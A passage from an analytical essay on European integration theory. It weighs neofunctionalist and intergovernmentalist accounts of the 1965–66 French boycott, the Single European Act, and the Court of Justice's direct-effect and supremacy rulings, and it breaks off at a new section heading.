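Among 34 organisations that deal with trade, the EU had by far the largest growth in both members (from 6 to 28) and policy areas (from 4 to 24). In Hooghe, Lenz and Marks's statistical tests, reported in their *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019), organisations that gained members also seemed to gain policies. Without the EU, this relationship was no longer statistically significant, but the estimated effect of an open-ended contract hardly changed.

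They also tested whether members that trade heavily with one another go on to integrate more policies, as the theory of functional spillover implies. Two of their three measures of trade showed a relationship at first, but it disappeared once they allowed for other differences between the organisations. This is a fairly serious problem for the idea that economic links are enough to make integration spread. Such links may still matter where the founders have already chosen an open-ended purpose.

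The EU's influence on such results shows why scholars cannot learn from its history how often narrow pools widen. Suppose 40 narrow organisations all have ambitious officials and well-organised users, and two of them grow into broad unions. A scholar who studied only those two would find that ambitious officials and organised users came before the growth, and might correctly describe how they contributed to it. But the 38 that stayed narrow had them too, so the chance of widening was only 5 per cent. Neofunctionalists built their theory on the Coal and Steel Community and the EEC, and Moravcsik drew his five episodes from the same history, so both accounts have this limitation.

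The larger data set has gaps too. It leaves out organisations with fewer than 30 permanent staff, many of which were probably narrow. Its 76 organisations do not include Euratom or Intelsat. Adding them would make the record of narrow bodies look even more static.

Studying each organisation separately could also miss some widening, because states that have pooled one task may create a new organisation for the next one instead of enlarging the old one. The Coal and Steel Community, for example, never took charge of farming or external trade. A researcher who counted only its policies would record a body that stayed narrow for fifty years, even though its six members founded the EEC within the Community's first six years.

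## The French boycott of 1965–66 and the retreat of spillover theory

Unlike Euratom, the EEC grew in its first years much as Haas had expected. The six governments cut tariffs faster than the Treaty of Rome required, and in January 1962 they agreed on the outline of a common agricultural policy. In 1965 the Commission tried to use that policy to win money and power for the common institutions. The French government responded by boycotting much of the EEC's work for seven months, and critics of neofunctionalism have cited the boycott ever since.

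### Farm finance and the Commission's package

The common agricultural policy kept food prices inside the EEC above those on the world market. If the governments set the price of wheat at, say, 100 a tonne when the world price was 60, an importer would pay a levy of 40 on each tonne from outside the EEC, so that it couldn't undercut European wheat. A French trader exporting surplus wheat would receive a refund of 40 a tonne, because buyers outside the EEC would pay only 60. France had grain to export and West Germany imported much of its food, so if all six members shared the cost of the refunds, Germans would help pay for French exports.

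By 1965 the governments were close to completing the system of common prices, but they had only temporary arrangements for sharing the cost. The French wanted a five-year settlement. According to the historian Piers Ludlow, the West Germans and the Dutch wanted one lasting a year or two, so that they could soon renegotiate it.

That spring Walter Hallstein, the German president of the Commission, offered France a settlement as part of a package. Levies on farm imports and customs duties on industrial goods would go directly to the Community, which until then had depended on national contributions. The package would also give the European Parliament more control over the budget and the Commission more power.

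Officials had technical reasons for linking these subjects. In a customs union, American wheat unloaded at Rotterdam might end up in a German mill, so it made little sense for the Dutch treasury to keep the levy. And if national parliaments no longer voted the money, some other parliament arguably should. But the governments could have gone on paying contributions, so they did not have to accept either link. The package was a textbook attempt at cultivated spillover, in which officials tied what France most wanted to measures its president was known to dislike.

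Hallstein thought de Gaulle would have to compromise because French farmers wanted the agricultural funding and France was to hold a direct presidential election in December. He also counted on the other five governments, but by Moravcsik's account almost all of them had rejected his institutional proposals by the end of June. Revised neofunctionalism would have predicted trouble, since Hallstein asked for a great deal without a powerful government firmly behind him. But neofunctionalists added these conditions to the theory with this failure in mind, so the theory cannot be credited with predicting it.

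### The empty chair and the Luxembourg compromise

De Gaulle told his cabinet in April 1965 that the Commission was "a spider seeking to trap France in its net". The deadline for agreeing on farm finance was 30 June. In earlier farm talks, ministers had "stopped the clock" and negotiated past the deadline. This time France, which held the chair, refused, and de Gaulle recalled France's permanent representative in Brussels.

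French officials then stayed away from meetings on new policies, a boycott that became known as the "empty chair". They still attended committees on existing policies, including farming and trade negotiations, and the French representative's deputy handled essential business in writing. France also made its next tariff cuts on schedule.

In September de Gaulle publicly attacked majority voting, which the Treaty of Rome would extend to many decisions on farming and trade from January 1966. He wanted any government to be able to veto a decision that threatened its vital interests, and to judge for itself what those interests were. His government also wanted the Commission to change its name, close its information service, give up its diplomatic missions and stop publishing proposals before the Council had seen them. In private he hoped to end the Commission's special right to propose laws.

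The other five governments declared in October that they would defend the treaty. They signalled that they might approach Britain, and they came close to resuming normal Council business without France. De Gaulle was also losing support at home. The main farmers' federation, which usually stayed out of party politics, advised its five million members to vote against him. He won only 44 per cent in the first round of the election and needed a run-off to beat François Mitterrand.

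The six settled the crisis in Luxembourg in January 1966. They agreed that when a majority could decide a matter but a member had very important interests at stake, they would try for a reasonable time to find a solution everyone could accept. France added a declaration that in such cases discussion must continue until all six agreed. The other five did not accept this, so the ministers recorded their disagreement about what should happen if they found no such solution, and went back to work. They also asked the Commission to consult governments before making important proposals.

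De Gaulle did not get the treaty revision he had wanted. The provisions for majority voting stayed in force, and the Luxembourg compromise had no legal standing. But ministers mostly avoided outvoting a government that claimed a vital interest. This suited other governments as well as France. West Germany and Italy did not want to be outvoted on farming, nor did the Dutch on transport. In April 1964 the West German government had already declared that only a unanimous Council could change cereal prices, and it invoked the compromise in 1985. Ten years after the crisis, eight of the nine members were still satisfied with the arrangement. Ministers began to vote regularly only around the time of the Single European Act.

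### The dispute over de Gaulle's motives

The boycott seemed to confirm Hoffmann's claim that governments would not trade away control in high politics. Most biographers and historians attributed it to de Gaulle's vision of an independent France leading a Europe free of American control, and Moravcsik complained that they took this vision for granted. In 2000 he argued that commercial interests, above all farm exports, were the predominant motive for de Gaulle's European policy and would have been sufficient on their own.

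On this reading, de Gaulle attacked majority voting because it endangered the farm policy. West Germany and others could have used their votes to reopen the financial terms or admit American grain under a world trade agreement. A veto would protect what French farmers had won. When the farmers turned against him anyway, he dropped his larger aims and settled for an informal veto and a deal on farm finance. Moravcsik also points out that de Gaulle repeatedly threatened to leave the EEC over farming but never over its institutions.

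The *Journal of Cold War Studies* published the argument with replies from six scholars. Gillingham (2000), in *A Test Case of Moravcsik's "Liberal Intergovernmentalist" Approach to European Integration*, agreed that Gaullist ideology had little to do with the crisis. Two others checked Moravcsik's sources and found mistakes.

Moravcsik had quoted de Gaulle as attributing Franco-American conflict solely to the fact that both countries were agricultural producers. Trachtenberg (2000), in *De Gaulle, Moravcsik, and Europe*, looked up the conversation and found that it concerned only a dispute in trade talks. Moravcsik had also written that de Gaulle never mentioned security at the January 1963 press conference where he vetoed Britain's application to join. But Vanke (2000), in *Reconstructing De Gaulle*, quoted de Gaulle as saying there that the six faced the same threat and that none had special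 military ties to outsiders.

In his reply, *Beyond Grain and Grandeur* (2000), Moravcsik conceded at least seven omissions or misreadings but kept his thesis. Lieshout, Segers and van der Vleuten (2004) made a more damaging check in *De Gaulle, Moravcsik, and The Choice for Europe*, examining 221 references in the parts of his book about de Gaulle. They judged 127 of them (57 per cent) inaccurate, according to *Is Liberal Intergovernmentalism Regressive?* (2019), a critical appendix that re-examines nine of his sources. Some references were to different negotiations. The appendix adds that Moravcsik had published no response by 2019.

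So many errors, mostly in one direction, are a good reason to check his account of de Gaulle before relying on it. They don't show that the opposite account is true, and his critics can also read too much into the evidence, as with de Gaulle's threat to leave the EEC over farming. The 2019 appendix treats the threat as a sign that geopolitics came first, because France would have lost the farm policy by leaving. Trachtenberg, who mostly disagrees with Moravcsik, thinks the threat supports him, but only partly, because de Gaulle expected West Germany to give way.

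The most persuasive conclusion is Trachtenberg's, that farm interests explain why de Gaulle settled but do not explain well why he started the boycott. Moravcsik himself reports that a farm finance agreement was near in June 1965, and that de Gaulle knew the boycott might endanger it. In January, French officials had advised de Gaulle that majority voting was unlikely to harm any vital French interest. If he had cared only about grain sales, he would probably have accepted the farm finance agreement.

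Vanke adds that the boycott ended once the six had settled the voting question, some months before they settled farm finance. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the French returned on condition that the farm talks moved quickly.

### What documents can show about motives

Moravcsik relied heavily on how often de Gaulle talked about commerce. But the EEC dealt mainly with trade and farming, so officials discussing it would talk about those subjects whatever their deeper aims. De Gaulle also gave different people different reasons. He told Konrad Adenauer in 1958 that the common market would force French industry to modernise, and told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in 1959 that he had accepted it because it tied the Germans to France. Vanke quotes the second remark against Moravcsik but finds it implausible as an explanation, partly because de Gaulle was speaking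 to Macmillan.

In *European integration*, a historian's reply to Moravcsik, Pine notes that heads of government often repeated their officials' briefing notes word for word. De Gaulle kept tighter control than most, but this is a problem for any study that infers a government's preferences from its leader's statements.

In the Fouchet Plan of 1961–62, de Gaulle proposed that the six governments coordinate foreign policy and defence without giving power to common institutions. Moravcsik argues that this plan for political union was largely a cover for commercial aims. In 1960 Alain Peyrefitte, later de Gaulle's information minister, had suggested in a memorandum that France could use such proposals to make its policy look more European. If Moravcsik is right, de Gaulle's talk of political union is poor evidence of his motives. But a historian who discounts de Gaulle's political statements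 as deception and takes his commercial ones at face value will find commercial motives whatever his real motives were. Moravcsik accepts that the claim of deception is his most speculative and that the documents supporting it are thin.

Vanke's alternative is also hard to test. He says de Gaulle wanted farm exports so that French industry would not have to support French farmers and could keep up with West German industry. If so, economic interests were part of de Gaulle's geopolitical aims, and almost any remark about wheat would fit the theory.

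Cases in which the two motives would lead to different actions are more useful. Harold Wilson's attempt to take Britain into the EEC in 1967 looks like one. Wilson told de Gaulle that Britain would accept the farm decisions already made, yet de Gaulle kept returning to Britain's closeness to the United States and vetoed entry again. Vanke concludes that farming was not the main obstacle. Moravcsik argues, mainly about the first veto, that the six had no permanent arrangement for farm finance until 1970, and that a British government inside the EEC before then could have blocked one, whatever it had promised. This is a reasonable use of his theory of credible commitment, but it doesn't explain why de Gaulle spent so much of the conversation on the United States.

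Moravcsik claimed in a later article, *Charles de Gaulle and Europe*, that most scholars now accept the economic interpretation. The criticism has continued, so the agreement cannot be as wide as he suggests.

### Haas's changing verdicts

In a new 1968 preface to *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas admitted that he had underestimated nationalism when he predicted that spillover would lead almost automatically to a political community. His theory dealt with people who pursue economic gains a little at a time, but de Gaulle was what Haas called a "dramatic-political" actor, who pursues large aims such as national greatness and will risk economic gains for them. Haas now thought that integration built on everyday interests was fragile, because people who want higher farm prices may have no commitment to a united Europe.

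This correction assumes that de Gaulle acted for geopolitical reasons. If Moravcsik is right, de Gaulle was pursuing economic interests of the kind Haas's theory already covered, and Haas's mistake was to expect people with such interests to support stronger common institutions.

In 1975 Haas published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. By then governments faced problems in energy, money and technology that extended well beyond western Europe, and they dealt with them in shifting groups instead of building up one regional centre. Niemann and Schmitter say he declared the theory "obsolete", though his title suggests it was only becoming so. In an introduction to a new edition of his 1958 book, published in 2004 after his death, he called the theory "no longer obsolescent". The single market and the euro had revived integration, and he thought scholars could combine neofunctionalism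 with newer work on how ideas and institutions shape interests. His opinion of the theory rose and fell with the Community's fortunes, which gives some support to Moravcsik's complaint that neofunctionalists reinterpreted their theory to fit events.

### Refutation or delay

The boycott refuted the 1958 prediction that a political community would emerge by the end of the transitional period. That period ended in 1969 without one, and by then governments were avoiding the majority votes they had promised to introduce. This was spillback in the sense that they withdrew from a commitment, although they did not abandon any common policy area.

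The EEC's existing work survived the boycott. The six kept the common farm policy and completed their customs union in July 1968, eighteen months early. In 1970 they gave the Community its own revenue from levies and customs duties and gave the Parliament limited powers over the budget, so much of Hallstein's package became law within five years of the boycott.

The Commission's linking of issues did not alone produce the 1970 agreement to give the Community its own revenue, though a neofunctionalist can call this delayed spillover. The technical case for such revenue was much the same in 1970 as in 1965, but the bargain available to France had changed. De Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou, insisted on permanent farm finance before he would let Britain join, which his partners wanted. Treating any later progress as delayed spillover would also mean that no stall could ever count against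 the theory.

The farmers' revolt is better evidence for Haas. De Gaulle was hostile to the common institutions and willing to take risks, yet he could not threaten to leave the customs union over voting rules, partly because a large group of French voters now depended on a common policy. French farmers had wanted export markets before the EEC existed, but membership gave them something specific to lose, and they defended it against their own government. However, they were defending existing prices and markets, and showed little interest in giving the Commission or the Parliament more power.

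## The Single European Act and the 1992 programme

For almost twenty years after the Luxembourg compromise, ministers seldom outvoted one another and the common market remained incomplete. The six had abolished tariffs among themselves by 1968, but governments still obstructed trade through non-tariff barriers. A manufacturer might have to redesign a machine to meet a neighbouring country's safety standard, wait while customs officers checked the paperwork, and then find that the country's public authorities bought only from domestic firms. In the mid-1980s the governments agreed to remove most of these barriers by the end of 1992. They also changed the treaty so that a qualified majority could pass most of the necessary laws.

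Neofunctionalists saw the agreement as a sign that spillover had resumed, while intergovernmentalists saw another bargain among the large states. Much of the argument is about the Commission's president, Jacques Delors, and Lord Cockfield, the commissioner responsible for the internal market.

### The White Paper and the Act

Delors, a former French finance minister, became president of the Commission in January 1985. Moravcsik's *A New Statecraft?* (1999) reports that Delors toured the capitals before taking office, hoping to find support for monetary integration, stronger institutions or a common defence policy, but found wide support only for the internal market. Cockfield, a former British trade minister, then drew up a White Paper of nearly 300 proposals on matters such as customs checks, product standards, plant health, services and indirect taxes. According to CVCE's *White Paper on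 the completion of the internal market* (1985), the Commission sent the White Paper to the Council on 14 June 1985, with a timetable ending on 31 December 1992.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Milan, the heads of government endorsed the programme's aims but disagreed about changing the treaty. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, thought it unnecessary. The Italian prime minister, Bettino Craxi, who chaired the summit, put the question to a vote. Seven of the ten governments supported a conference on treaty reform. According to Colli in *1985*, the conference opened on 9 September. A majority could call the conference, but any new treaty still needed every government's consent.

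The conference produced the Single European Act, which foreign ministers signed in February 1986. Its Article 100a, as reproduced by CVCE, allowed the Council to adopt most single-market measures by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission and in cooperation with the Parliament. Measures on taxes, the free movement of people and employees' rights still required unanimity.

Shortly after the Act came into force in July 1987, the British minister Lynda Chalker told Parliament that its main effect so far had been a common position on vehicle emissions, which the unanimity requirement had previously blocked (Hansard, *Single European Act*).

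### Three readings of the same events

Sandholtz and Zysman argue in *1992: Recasting the European Bargain* (1989) that America's relative decline and Japan's rise made European elites rethink their interests. National economic strategies had also failed in several countries, and the left had changed its views. The Commission proposed the single market as a response, and a coalition of large firms from different countries supported it. Commission officials take the lead in this account, as neofunctionalists expect. But the original pressure comes from world markets, whereas Haas expected it to come from earlier integration.

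Moravcsik, in *Negotiating the Single European Act* (1991), attributed the Act to bargains among Britain, France and Germany, not to an alliance of the Commission, the Parliament and business groups. He thought these bargains were possible because the three governments wanted broadly similar economic policies after 1983, when France's Socialist government gave up trying to expand its economy alone, and because France and Germany could threaten to go ahead without Britain.

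In the same year, Jeppe Tranholm-Mikkelsen argued that neofunctionalism had become useful again. He saw functional spillover in the way an open market made differences in national social rules and currencies harder to ignore. He saw political spillover in the activity of big business and cultivated spillover in the work of the Delors Commission. But he treated neofunctionalism as a partial theory, because outside events and determined national leaders could also speed up or stop integration.

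Historians can compare these readings with the record on why governments changed course, who put the programme together, whether business pushed for it, and why Britain accepted a new treaty.

### What the record shows

After becoming president of France in 1981, François Mitterrand at first tried to revive the economy by stimulating consumption, while German policymakers gave priority to monetary stability, according to CVCE's *Preparations for the Single European Act*. France reversed course in 1983, almost two years before Delors took over the Commission, so his leadership cannot explain the reversal. World competition mattered too. In July 1985 the British trade minister, Paul Channon, justified the single market partly by the need to compete with the United States and Japan (Hansard, 1985). Sandholtz and Zysman also count the failure of national strategies as a cause, so they and Moravcsik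 disagree less about why governments changed course than about who took advantage of the change.

Governments were also removing trade barriers on their own, in agreements between France and Germany, and in worldwide trade talks. This suggests that much of the demand for open markets did not depend on the EEC. A neofunctionalist could reply that the customs union had encouraged firms to invest across borders, which made the remaining barriers more costly to them. To support this, researchers would have to show that such investment grew faster inside the customs union than among similar countries outside it.

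The Commission has a stronger claim to have put the programme together. It had proposed a general plan against technical barriers in 1969, which led to more than a hundred directives over the next decade or so. Karl-Heinz Narjes, Cockfield's predecessor, began another programme in 1981 and by 1984 had secured a common customs form and a special Council for internal market questions. Meanwhile, British, Dutch and German members of the European Parliament had formed the Kangaroo Group, which organised large firms to support removing barriers. One official recalled that Cockfield found most of his proposals in "the desk drawers of Commission officials". The Commission therefore supplied the package, but Delors and Cockfield invented little of it. Its earlier plans had achieved much less, which suggests that what changed in the 1980s was the governments' willingness to agree.

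The role of big business is harder to judge. Between 1979 and 1984 Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, organised large electronics firms and encouraged multinational companies to form the European Round Table of Industrialists. Salén and Ballor describe in *Business Forums and Industrial Policy* how the Commission created other groups of business leaders to advise it, including the Big 12 Roundtable, and developed ESPRIT, an information technology research programme. Wisse Dekker, the head of Philips, proposed a plan for an open market in 1984, but he had worked it out with Commission and Council officials.

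Moravcsik reports that immediately after the White Paper, the Round Table discouraged the Commission from pursuing the 1992 programme, and became an influential supporter soon after the governments had agreed. If he is right, the best-known business group did not push governments into the programme. Haas described firms turning to the common institutions of their own accord, but here commissioners had helped to organise the firms. Some of that early work was about research programmes, and a firm could want European money for research without wanting more competition at home.

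Britain already wanted most of the programme. Hansard's *EC internal market white paper* records Thatcher telling Parliament in July 1985 that much of the White Paper matched British objectives, although she saw difficulties over taxes and abolishing frontier controls. After the vote in Milan, she could either join the conference or let the others negotiate without Britain. The threat of exclusion may therefore explain why she accepted a new treaty.

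It explains less about the treaty's contents. In a working paper on Kohl, Thatcher and Mitterrand, Skalli Housseini describes the single market programme as the three leaders' "lowest common denominator". The Act also left taxes and the free movement of people under unanimity, which protected Britain on both subjects Thatcher had questioned. In a dissertation based on several archives, Bienek (2020) notes that scholars still argue about how she could sign the Act and later say she did not like it.

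### Moravcsik's test for entrepreneurs

In his 1999 article, Moravcsik asked when officials of a common institution change the result of a treaty negotiation. They have no vote or formal control of the agenda in these negotiations, so they have to rely on persuasion. They can launch proposals, mediate between governments, or mobilise support inside the member states. Moravcsik called them informal entrepreneurs. He thought governments should seldom need them, because governments employ millions of people and constantly negotiate with one another.

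On this view, officials matter only if they can supply ideas or information that the governments lack. Otherwise their work is redundant, because a government would have done it anyway, or futile, because the governments do not want the result. In *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* (1999), Moravcsik compared a redundant official to the oxygen in a fire, which is necessary but nearly always present and so does not explain why a particular fire broke out.

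He then compared five advantages that officials might have over governments: exceptional political skill, a reputation for impartiality, the legitimacy to speak for Europe, technical expertise, and better connections across ministries and firms. Each would lead to a different pattern of influence. If impartiality mattered most, the Commission should have been especially useful in talks on farming and currencies, where governments had most to gain by hiding what they would accept. If skill mattered most, the same person should have succeeded repeatedly. Connections should matter most when an issue is new, involves many ministries, and has supporters who have not yet organised.

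| Negotiation | Leading officials | Moravcsik's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Rome, 1955–57 | Monnet and his associates | Monnet promoted Euratom and secretly urged national leaders to drop the common market |
| Farm policy, 1960s | Hallstein and Sicco Mansholt, the farm commissioner | Governments ignored the Commission's plan for low prices and open trade |
| European Monetary System, which limited exchange-rate movements, 1978–79 | Roy Jenkins, Commission president | French and German leaders designed it and ignored Jenkins's proposal for large transfers to poorer countries |
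| Single European Act, 1985–86 | Delors, Cockfield and some members of the Parliament | They combined scattered proposals and mobilised firms, but did little mediation |
| Maastricht treaty, agreed in 1991 | Delors | He influenced a few secondary matters, such as money for poorer countries, but lost most disputes with Germany |

Moravcsik explains the exception by failures inside the member states. Multinational firms had not yet organised. Ministries often sided with the protected industries they regulated and opposed liberalisation. No single ministry was responsible for food rules, customs forms, financial services and industrial standards together, so none had both the knowledge and the incentive to combine them. The Commission was smaller and dealt with all these subjects, so it could assemble the package, although it could not change how the large governments divided the gains.

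This was a considerable change from his 1991 article, in which he had rejected an alliance of the Commission, the Parliament and business as the explanation. He still considered the officials' influence secondary. By then he also attributed it more to their institutions than to Delors, who succeeded in 1985 but could not get his way on monetary union a few years later. Delors later called this his "greatest surprise" of the Maastricht negotiations. Delors's mixed record shows that skill alone was not enough, but a skilful official may still have used the opportunity of 1985 better than another would have.

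Moravcsik found no missed opportunities in the other four negotiations, but his method could have overlooked some. He looked for participants who complained about the result, later commentators who identified agreements that governments had missed, and important interests that nobody had considered. In the one case he did find, by his own account, the supporters of the single market had not organised before the 1980s and ministers had not noticed the possible package. Similar missed gains in the other negotiations would have produced few complaints.

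Oran Young, a scholar of international regimes, objected that Moravcsik had neglected the mediator's main task, which is to help governments out of the deadlock that may result when they bluff and make threats to improve their terms. Moravcsik replied that a government with reason to deceive its partners has the same reason to deceive a mediator who has no power over it. He also thought that delays usually came from domestic politics. Talks on nuclear weapons, for example, moved slowly for years and then quickly after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims. Moravcsik's reply is persuasive for treaty negotiations within the EEC, where a small group of democratic governments met constantly. He accepted that agreement might be harder to reach in larger groups, among less capable governments, or under looser rules.

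### A counterfactual for the White Paper

An example with invented figures shows the difference between an official's presence and influence. Suppose three governments are considering three measures that would bring them the following annual gains and losses.

| Measure | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open markets in services | +6 | −2 | −1 |
| Common plant-health rules | −1 | +5 | −2 |
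| Simpler customs checks | −1 | −1 | +5 |
| **All three together** | **+4** | **+2** | **+2** |

If separate groups of ministers decide on each measure by unanimity, all three fail, because at least one government loses from each. As a package, the measures benefit every government, with total gains of 8 a year. Suppose the Commission assembles the package in 1985 and the governments accept it.

Measuring the Commission's influence requires asking what would have happened without it. If Britain had the same package ready and the other governments would have accepted it that year, the Commission's influence was zero. If the governments would have assembled the package themselves in 1987, its influence was two years of gains, or 16. Crediting the Commission with the whole value of the market over ten years would give 80.

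If the Commission added a common tax that cost Britain 6 a year, Britain's total would fall from +4 to −2 and Britain would refuse the package. The Commission's campaign for the tax would be futile, however active its officials were.

In the actual negotiations, Britain had made integrated proposals, but they gained little support. Moravcsik thinks it unlikely that a programme as broad as the White Paper would have emerged as quickly or as thoroughly without encouragement from the Commission, the Parliament and Council officials. His view falls between the first two possibilities and the larger claims for Delors, although he does not estimate how long the delay would have been. Even a short delay might have mattered a great deal if one of the three large governments had changed before it ended.

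If the British proposals failed because nobody outside Britain had worked out how the parts fitted together, Moravcsik is right that the Commission supplied organisation. If they failed because other governments distrusted proposals from Britain, the Commission also supplied impartiality, an explanation he rejects. Historians could test the two explanations by comparing how French and German officials responded to similar measures from London and from the Commission.

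### Agenda-setting in everyday legislation

Moravcsik chose treaty negotiations because officials have no formal powers in them, which makes the effect of their persuasion easier to isolate. Other political scientists found that the Commission had more influence over ordinary legislation, where the rules favoured it. It alone could propose most laws, and the Council needed unanimity to amend its proposals even when a qualified majority could pass them.

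Suppose five governments want to cut exhaust emissions by 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90 per cent respectively. Each prefers the option closest to its own figure, and without a law there will be no cut. Under unanimity, the government that wants 30 per cent will block any cut above 60 per cent, because that is further from its own figure than no cut.

If four of the five governments' votes are enough to pass a law, the Commission can propose a 90 per cent cut. Four governments prefer this to no law and outvote the fifth. Amendments require unanimity, so the government that wants 90 per cent can block them. If four votes were also enough to amend the proposal, the governments that want 30, 50, 60 and 70 per cent would reduce the cut to 70 per cent. The amendment rule therefore lets the Commission obtain a cut 20 percentage points larger, without having to know anything the governments don't.

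In 1994 George Tsebelis argued that the Parliament had gained a similar power through the cooperation procedure that the Act introduced. If the Commission accepted a parliamentary amendment, a qualified majority of governments could adopt it, but only a unanimous Council could change it. Mark Pollack argued in 1997 that the Commission's power to set the agenda depended on the rules for voting and amendment. That power also depends on what governments want, since the Commission in the example would fail if one of the four supporting governments preferred no law.

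Moravcsik did not deny these formal powers. He argued that people pay attention to an institution that controls the agenda, and that scholars should not mistake this attention for evidence of persuasive skill. His findings about treaties are therefore compatible with those about legislation. Intergovernmentalists would point out that governments had also chosen the voting rules, but governments did not necessarily foresee every law the Commission would obtain under those rules.

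Studies of everyday policy, like studies of treaties, need to establish what governments would have chosen without the Commission. Crespy and Menz, in *Commission Entrepreneurship and the Debasing of Social Europe*, describe how the Commission defined problems and built alliances to promote market liberalisation at the expense of social regulation. This counts as influence if governments would otherwise have chosen more social regulation, but not if most already wanted liberalisation and were content to let the Commission propose it.

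The governments negotiated the Single European Act themselves, but they then had to turn the 1992 programme's nearly 300 proposals into law, many of them under the new majority rule. The Commission drafted these laws and could choose what to propose, so it may have influenced the single market more after the governments signed the Act than during the negotiations.

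## The Court of Justice and the limits of government control

While ministers in the 1960s and 1970s avoided outvoting one another, the Court of Justice made the Treaty of Rome much harder for them to ignore. Governments had created the Court to settle disputes about the treaty. Its judges went on to require national courts to set aside conflicting national laws, although the treaty's text did not state this requirement. Moravcsik accepts that neofunctionalists have been right about much of this, so the two sides mainly dispute whether governments could have stopped the Court and chose not to.

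### Direct effect, supremacy and Cassis de Dijon

At first the Court could only declare that a state had broken the treaty, after a complaint from the Commission or another government. Garrett, Kelemen and Schulz (1998) point out in *The European Court of Justice, National Governments, and Legal Integration* that a government that ignored such a judgment faced no penalty until the Maastricht treaty.

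The treaty also contained the preliminary reference procedure, which looked like a technical aid for national judges. A national court that is unsure what European law means can pause a case and ask the Court of Justice. The Court answers, and the national court then decides the case. The Court does not formally rule on the national law, but its answer often leaves the national judge little choice.

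One such reference came from the Netherlands, where the transport company Van Gend en Loos had to pay a duty of 8 per cent instead of 3 on a chemical from West Germany. The treaty forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods. Three of the six governments told the Court that this was a promise between states, which a company could not enforce. In 1963 the Court ruled that the company could rely on the ban in a Dutch court. This doctrine, called direct effect, covers rules that are clear and unconditional and do not depend on further action by national or European authorities.

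A year later the Court ruled on the case of Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who had refused to pay a small electricity bill. He argued that Italy had broken the treaty by nationalising its electricity industry and creating the state company ENEL. Italy had passed the nationalisation law after ratifying the treaty, and its constitutional court held that the later law prevailed. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964) the Court of Justice established the doctrine of supremacy, ruling that treaty law takes precedence over national law because otherwise any state could cancel its obligations by passing a new law.

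After these rulings, a firm could sue in its national courts instead of having to persuade the Commission or a government to complain on its behalf. A government that refused to comply would then be disobeying its own courts. Enforcement depended on national judges, however, and the German and Italian constitutional courts accepted the supremacy of European law only gradually and with reservations.

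The Court later applied direct effect to directives, which are European laws that each government has to write into national law. In the *Francovich* case of 1991, Italy had failed to set up a scheme, required by a directive, to guarantee the wages of workers whose employers went bankrupt. The Court ruled that a state must compensate people for losses caused by such a failure, even when the directive has no direct effect.

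The ruling with the greatest effect on trade was about a French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon. It contained 15 to 20 per cent alcohol, but German law required at least 25 per cent in fruit liqueurs. The German government said the rule protected health and consumers. In 1979 the Court rejected this defence and held that goods lawfully sold in one member state should normally be allowed into the others. A state could still keep them out for a compelling reason, such as a real danger to health.

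Before the ruling, the Commission had tried to open markets by getting governments to agree on a common standard for each product. Afterwards, it argued that states could accept one another's standards and needed common rules only where there were good reasons to exclude foreign goods, and it used this approach in the 1985 White Paper. Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier argued in 1994 that the ruling did not produce this policy by itself, and that it mattered because the Commission used it to start a political debate. The governments therefore voted on the single market after a change in the law that they had not negotiated.

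### Whether the Court leads governments or follows them

In *Europe Before the Court* (1993), Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli argued that legal integration fitted Haas's theory closely. Judges, private litigants, the Commission's lawyers and specialists in European law drove the process, and each group had something to gain from it. For example, a local judge who referred a case to the Court of Justice might be able to set aside an act of parliament, which ordinary judges in many countries could not otherwise do.

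Burley and Mattli saw functional spillover in legal reasoning, because each ruling supplied premises for the next. They also described law as a "mask", because its technical language hid the political effects of rulings, and as a "shield", because politicians who attacked the judges risked appearing to attack the rule of law.

Geoffrey Garrett argued in 1992 that the Court's decisions were consistent with the preferences of powerful governments, above all France and Germany. He argued that governments need judges because no treaty can settle every dispute in advance, but that they will ignore or curb judges who stray too far from their preferences. In his view, Germany could accept losing the Cassis case because its exporters stood to gain so much from open markets. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the German government had argued for the opposite result in court.

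Garrett later developed a more precise model with Kelemen and Schulz. In it, the Court decides whether to rule against a government, the government decides whether to comply, and the other governments decide whether to help it by changing the law or the treaty. The table lists the model's four outcomes and shows how each side ranks them.

| Outcome | Court's ranking | Government's ranking |
|---|---|---|
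| The Court upholds the national law | 3rd | 1st |
| The Court rules against the government, which complies | 1st | 3rd |
| The government refuses, and the others join it in restraining the Court | 4th | 2nd |
| The government refuses, and the others do nothing | 2nd | 4th |

If the government can count on the other governments' help, it will refuse to comply with a ruling against it, because it prefers restraining the Court to obeying it. The judges foresee this and uphold the national law. If the other governments will not help, the government prefers obeying the Court to defying it alone, so the judges rule against it.

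Neither case produces open conflict. An observer would see only that governments never punish the court, which could mean either that the judges are free of government control or that they are careful not to provoke it. Open conflict occurs only if someone misjudges how the others will react or one side has a special reason to accept a bad outcome. For example, judges may value consistency with a clear precedent more than they fear defiance, and a government may find compliance too damaging at home. The model also predicts that governments will act together more readily when a line of rulings harms many of them.

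Garrett and colleagues tested these expectations on controversial cases, because governments that say nothing about a ruling may approve of it, not care or be deferring to the Court. In 1974 a trader challenged a French quota on banana imports. The Court ruled that such quotas became illegal after the EEC's transitional period, even where members had no common policy to replace them. But it let this quota stand because France had imposed it before the period ended, so France had no ruling against it to defy.

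In 1979 the Court applied this precedent to British restrictions on potatoes and then to French restrictions on mutton. France had announced that it would ignore a ruling on mutton, and it did. The judges had little reason to expect the governments to retaliate jointly, because overturning the decision would have required every government's consent and Britain wanted to sell mutton in France. The dispute ended in 1980, when ministers created a common policy for sheep meat, as France had wanted. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing suggested giving the four largest states more judges, but his proposal failed.

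The mutton case is hard to reconcile with Garrett's original claim, since the Court ruled against one of the two governments he expected it to follow. The case fits the later model, which gives more weight to a government's allies than to its size. But that model also assumes that the judges want to extend European law, as Burley and Mattli had said.

Garrett and colleagues also inferred that the judges should have become more cautious after 1987, when the Single European Act made it easier for a majority of governments to pass laws reversing the Court's decisions. Within four years, the Court issued *Francovich* and an equally bold ruling on pensions. These rulings do not refute the model, because both rested on the treaty, which governments could still change only unanimously.

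### Pierson's gaps in control

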